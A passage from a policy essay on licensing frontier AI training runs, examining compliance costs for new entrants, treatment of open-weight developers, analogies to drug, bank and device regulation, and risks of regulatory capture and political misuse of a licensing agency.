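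A $10 million application would rarely stop a company that can already pay for a frontier run. It would add about 1.6% to the more than $600 million that Larkfield's chips would cost. The risk of refusal matters more. Suppose a challenger expects a $100 million run to bring in $130 million, a gain of $30 million. If applying costs $10 million and there is a one-in-five chance of refusal after the company has spent $30 million it can't recover, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 − 10, or $8 million. That might put off investors who would have backed the run without a licensing requirement.

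The number of current frontier developers also leaves out the challengers a license would affect most, companies that have trained models at a tenth of the threshold and want to move up. It won't show how many of them decide not to try.

### Waivers, subsidies and registration

Governments can reduce fees for small companies. The 2024 model act provided for fee exemptions, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended subsidies for smaller organizations. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data, but waives the fee for a qualifying small company's first application.

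Waiving the license fee would remove only part of a new firm's costs, because under what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, the applicant also has to produce the evidence. If compliance cost the firm $10 million and the fee were $500,000 of that, a waiver would leave 95% of the cost. A subsidy could cover more, such as by having government testers run the dangerous-capability tests for free. Neither a waiver nor a subsidy would shorten a delay. The agency also could not safely relax the security requirements for small companies, because a thief gains as much from stealing a small company's model weights as a large one's.

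Hadfield proposed starting with registration, a lighter requirement than licensing, though she expected licensing to be necessary eventually. Developers would register their largest models with a national agency and disclose the training data, the size, the tests and what they knew about the model's abilities. Nobody could buy or sell the services of an unregistered model. The agency could use this information to develop standards, and could withdraw a registration if, for example, a company sold to a forbidden customer. Registration would place little burden on newcomers, but it would not stop a dangerous run before it began.

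### Developers who publish their weights

A license to train does not by itself forbid publishing a model's weights, but its conditions might. Under the framework that Romney and his colleagues proposed in 2024, a developer could have published a low-risk model openly. If a license required a developer to protect a model's weights from theft, with no end date, the developer could not publish them.

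Howard points out that an open model could not offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one trained the same way on the same data, because anyone could fine-tune the open model for a new purpose. An agency that took this seriously would judge an open model by the most harmful version someone could make of it, so an open developer would face a stricter test than a closed one with an equally capable model. Many open developers would also find it harder to recover the fixed costs of licensing, because they give the model away.

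Whether keeping open models out is a flaw depends on the model. Howard argues that open weights let outside experts find weaknesses and prepare defenses, and he cites researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that fewer developers would create single points of failure. These are good reasons to exempt ordinary open models from licensing, but they are weaker for a model that can plan a serious attack. Defenders may need months to fix what an attacker can exploit in a day, and a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them.

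Open models also limit what an American license could achieve. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing is especially inadequate if it covers only work above a certain scale. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, and many of the strongest came from Chinese companies. If licensing delayed American open developers by more than three months, their users could switch to a foreign model that no American official had reviewed. Users of closed American models could do the same.

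### What compliance is likely to cost

The $10 million figure in these examples is hypothetical, and published estimates mostly cover requirements less demanding than licensing. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, warns that AI rules could cost businesses billions of dollars in total, based on estimates for California's privacy rules and the federal reporting requirement. Privacy rules apply to a great many companies, so that total is a poor guide to the cost of a single application to train a model.

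The Commerce Department estimated that companies covered by its reporting rule would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on their reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

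A training license would cost more than reporting alone because it also requires security, containment and outside testing. The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate with its 2025 model act, but the center had already dropped the training permit, so the estimate does not include one. If an application cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the challenger in the first example would spend 1% of its budget on it and still lose 60% to the 60-day delay.

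### New entrants in drugs, banking and medical devices

Drug regulation offers the longest record of how licensing affects an industry. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works, in addition to proving that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Part of the decline had other causes, since new drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the same law. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Larger companies suffered less, and their sales benefited from the weaker competition. Critics of AI licensing predict a similar advantage for large AI companies.

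Thierer and Neil Chilson criticized the idea of copying this system in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. By contrast, an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. Both cases are evidence about how delay affects patients, but not about whether new companies could enter the industry.

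When fewer firms enter a market, people can easily blame licensing too much. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year to almost none. Many people blamed regulation, but Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway, because of low interest rates and a weak economy. A drop in the number of AI startups after a licensing law could also have other causes, such as the price of chips or a fall in investment.

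Medical devices are the most useful comparison for designing a license. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months (34%) longer than later applicants. Small companies were less likely to be first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the wait, but approval times fell considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. An AI agency could publish its tests and passing scores before it accepted applications. Under the loose criteria of the 2024 model act, a company that had applied before would know much better than a newcomer what the judges wanted.

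## Would the companies come to control the agency that licenses them?

A licensing agency may end up serving the companies it licenses, a process economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, makes the same point. Officials may depend on the companies for technical advice, hope to work for them later, adopt rules the companies drafted, or grant licenses as favors.

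### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. He thought that industries most want the government to control the entry of new competitors, because a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms, while a cash subsidy attracts new firms that share it. As evidence he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

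Voters tolerate this because each of them loses little. Stigler put the cost of limits on oil imports at no less than $5 billion a year, roughly $25 per American. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company could gain millions from the limits and would campaign against a politician who refused to support them.

The theory predicts that leading AI developers will want licenses that newcomers struggle to get. But two of Stigler's other findings suggest that a training license would protect these developers less than airline regulation protected airlines. Occupations that competed in a national market, such as engineers and college teachers, had no licensing or only partial licensing, because one state could not shut out competitors from the rest of the country. AI developers face a similar problem worldwide, since their customers could switch to a foreign model. Stigler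 also found that states with more livestock were slower to license veterinarians. Farmers, as the customers, were well placed to organize against licensing, and many large buyers of AI also have their own lobbyists.

Stigler probably claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his article's weaknesses, and Stigler acknowledged that his statistics on licensed occupations were not robust. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines against the wishes of most of the large carriers, and the Civil Aeronautics Board later closed. Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied the 1962 drug law, has since offered a less absolute version, in which rules with real safety benefits can still favor large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A training license could likewise make a catastrophe less likely while protecting the companies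 that already hold licenses.

### Rules that are too weak

Capture can also leave an industry with too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews about American AI policy: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and researchers, six with people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people from European and British organizations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

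The interviewer showed people a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. These came up most often:

| Form of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or supplying academic researchers | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
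| Officials' respect for executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two doubted this was happening. One said developers had not yet commercialized their products, a reason that has become weaker since 2024. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars.

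These counts record the opinions of a small group that the researchers did not select at random. The interviews also took place before any of the governments concerned enforced rules on general-purpose AI, so they are better evidence about lobbying over laws than about how companies would treat a licensing agency.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news articles instead and found 249 instances of capture. The articles covered large international AI events, and the team found 27 established patterns of corporate influence in them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation, an argument for weaker rules. News reports miss whatever companies keep private, and they may exaggerate the importance of public arguments.

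A weak licensing regime might set its threshold just above the runs that the leading companies plan, or set a passing score that they already meet. One interviewee described to Wei and colleagues how companies tried to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. An agency could also be lenient with established companies and strict with newcomers, which would combine the two kinds of capture.

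### Could the agency check an application?

An agency that cannot check an application has to trust the applicant. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that in AI these are the dominant companies, which have their own interests at stake.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether the US government could run a licensing system for AI. They argue that an agency would often have to write its standards before anyone knew how people would use a model. Car regulators can design crash tests that imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. They also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff to write criteria, review applications and revoke licenses. A new agency with sole responsibility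 might duplicate the work of existing agencies without gaining their expertise. Stanford HAI's brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says that creating the agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

Agencies can learn to license some kinds of AI. Guha and colleagues report that by August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. But those devices have narrow uses, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models.

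Skilled staff can still come under pressure to approve products quickly. The FDA's median review time for drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency saved some of this time by relying on less evidence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the review work, and in return the FDA has agreed to deadlines. That makes the FDA partly dependent on the companies, but patients also wanted faster decisions, so the shorter times do not prove capture.

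Judging forecasts would make an AI agency more dependent on the companies, because the applicant holds the data. Suppose Larkfield's application reports three earlier models, trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which scored 0%, 20% and 40% on its hacking test. These scores fit its formula exactly and support its prediction of 60% for the finished model, with a range of 46% to 74%. But the application omits an experimental model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations using a method that Larkfield plans to use again in March. That model scored 45%, about 15 points above the formula. If the new run gained as much, the prediction would rise to 75% and the range to between 61% and 89%. Larkfield's safeguards can contain only a model that scores up to 80%, so the missing result could change the board's decision. The board would have no reason to suspect the omission, because the three reported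 scores fit the formula.

Larkfield's engineers might leave out the experiment in good faith, because they think the method will matter less in a larger run. Even if the board knew about the experiment, it would have trouble arguing with them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies is like debating the military about its own statistics, since the other side knows more and can always produce more figures.

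A law could require applicants to report every test result, including those from experiments, and let inspectors compare the application with the company's internal records. Over time, officials would also gain an advantage over each company, because they would see every applicant's forecasts and results, while the company would see only its own. Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Officials could then practice judging real forecasts before they had the power to refuse a run.

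### Who pays the auditor?

Private auditors could supply the skills an agency lacks, which is why the Center for AI Policy relied on them in its 2025 model act. But a company that pays its auditor can replace it. Wei and colleagues warn that AI auditors may lack independence, and one of their interviewees noted that auditors attend and speak at the same events as industry representatives.

Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors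 reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

An AI agency could assign auditors in the same way and charge developers a fixed fee. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than checking a measurement of chimney smoke, which a second inspector can repeat, because two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Guha and colleagues also cite a Belgian study in which detailed rules made auditors more independent and reduced their errors. AI auditors do not yet have comparable rules.

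### Officials who come from the industry

Many of the people best able to judge training plans work for the companies that would submit them. If the agency hires them, they may favor former colleagues or, if they expect to return to industry, avoid offending a future employer. The one-page framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules to "mitigate capture and revolving door concerns" but does not specify them.

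The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act set three-year limits on senior officials moving between the agency and frontier developers in either direction. These limits would block the most direct exchange, in which an official approves a run in February and joins the company in June. They would also leave the agency with less current knowledge. A developer's former employee eligible for a senior post in December 2026 would have left the industry by December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1. The limits would also have to cover the private technical evaluators who help the judges, or a company could influence decisions through them.

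Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and AI companies mattered in early 2024. Some saw no major problem yet. Others pointed to Cédric O, a former French government minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have benefited the company. One interviewee expected movement to increase sharply once regulation began, because the interpretation of a single line of law could decide whether a company survived.

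Better pay and career prospects inside the agency would make officials less interested in leaving, and Wei and colleagues suggest investing in both. Stigler recommended something similar for the commission that regulated railroads and trucking. He thought preaching to its members would achieve nothing, and that the government should reward them on some basis unrelated to their services to the industry. An AI agency could, for instance, promote staff whose predictions about models proved accurate.

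### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Companies can influence an agency before it exists by lobbying over the law that creates it. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

When Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, critics took his request as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead. Stigler's theory supports this reading. But a company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, and some executives may sincerely want protection against risks their competitors create. Some of the critics also had interests to defend. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies' accusations of capture when these seem to serve the accuser, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The firm announced in 2023 that it would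 fund political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation.

Developers' later behavior only weakly supports the theory that they want licenses as a barrier to competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill relies on audits rather than licenses. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. This pattern fits better with companies wanting light rules than with companies wanting to shut out rivals.

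The former staffer suggested another motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing extra. OpenAI's 2026 recommendations on safety documents and monitoring could fit this, since OpenAI has already adopted similar practices. But a company that believed in those practices would recommend them too, so the recommendations do not reveal OpenAI's motive. A legislator can better judge the recommendations by asking which companies could comply with them and what OpenAI would have to change.

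In September 2026 Hawley rejected the industry's proposals. MeriTalk reports that he accused AI executives of seeking an exemption from antitrust law, permission to collaborate and a role in writing the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he told a Senate hearing. The motives for seeking an antitrust exemption are hard to judge. Developers that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit for restricting competition, so an exemption would serve a safety purpose, but it could also let them agree not to compete in other ways.

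President Trump said that strict regulation would ruin the companies asking for it. If he was right, self-interest would not explain why they asked. But if Hawley's suspicion is correct, the companies may expect to help write the rules and so keep them mild. Neither man offered evidence that would settle the matter.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed disclosing officials' meetings with lobbyists, but most doubted that transparency alone would do enough. Wei and colleagues would also give groups outside the industry access before anyone drafts a law, because the first draft largely determines what is debated later. These measures would also expose pressure from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens might try to sway a central regulator too.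 If they succeeded, the agency could refuse a safe training run to protect them from competition.

### Political favor and punishment

Politicians may also use a licensing agency to control the companies. Stigler recognized that a government can single out an industry for its own purposes as well as serve it. An official could pressure a company just by delaying its license. If Larkfield's cluster costs $6 million a day and has no other work, a 30-day delay costs $180 million. A company facing that loss has good reason to donate to the right campaign, hire the president's allies, or adjust what its model writes about politicians.

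Events in 2026 show how much can depend on a president's wishes even without a licensing law. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the president had pulled back a more ambitious draft of his June executive order on AI because he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. If a president can stop a model or drop a rule, companies will lobby him personally.

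Fixed deadlines and appeals would limit this power, and the 2024 model act had both. Its randomly chosen panels would also make it harder for a company or a politician to know in advance whom to approach. Published decisions would be a further check, because if the agency approved Larkfield's run and refused a rival's with the same predicted scores and equally strong safeguards, the rival could show a court that the two were treated differently. The agency could leave out trade secrets and still publish its reasons, each judge's score and, after release, how the forecast compared with the result. Publication would do less to expose data an applicant had hidden, because a well-reasoned decision can rest on incomplete figures.

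ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on a national regulator with adequate independence from politics, which could shut down training runs, revoke licenses and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. A published critique of the plan argues that a regulator in China would lack this independence, because the central government, local officials and favored companies can all put pressure on it. As a precedent, the critic cites local governments in Hebei and Shandong, which protected their industries between 2013 and 2017 by underreporting air pollution and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that had become a source of regional pride might get similar protection.

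The critic therefore recommends designing the system around competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear regulators answer to ministries that the Communist Party leads, but International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors also work in the country under a treaty. For AI, foreign inspectors might check a cluster's records against its license to verify the amount of computation, but they would still need the company's data to judge a forecast of the model's abilities.
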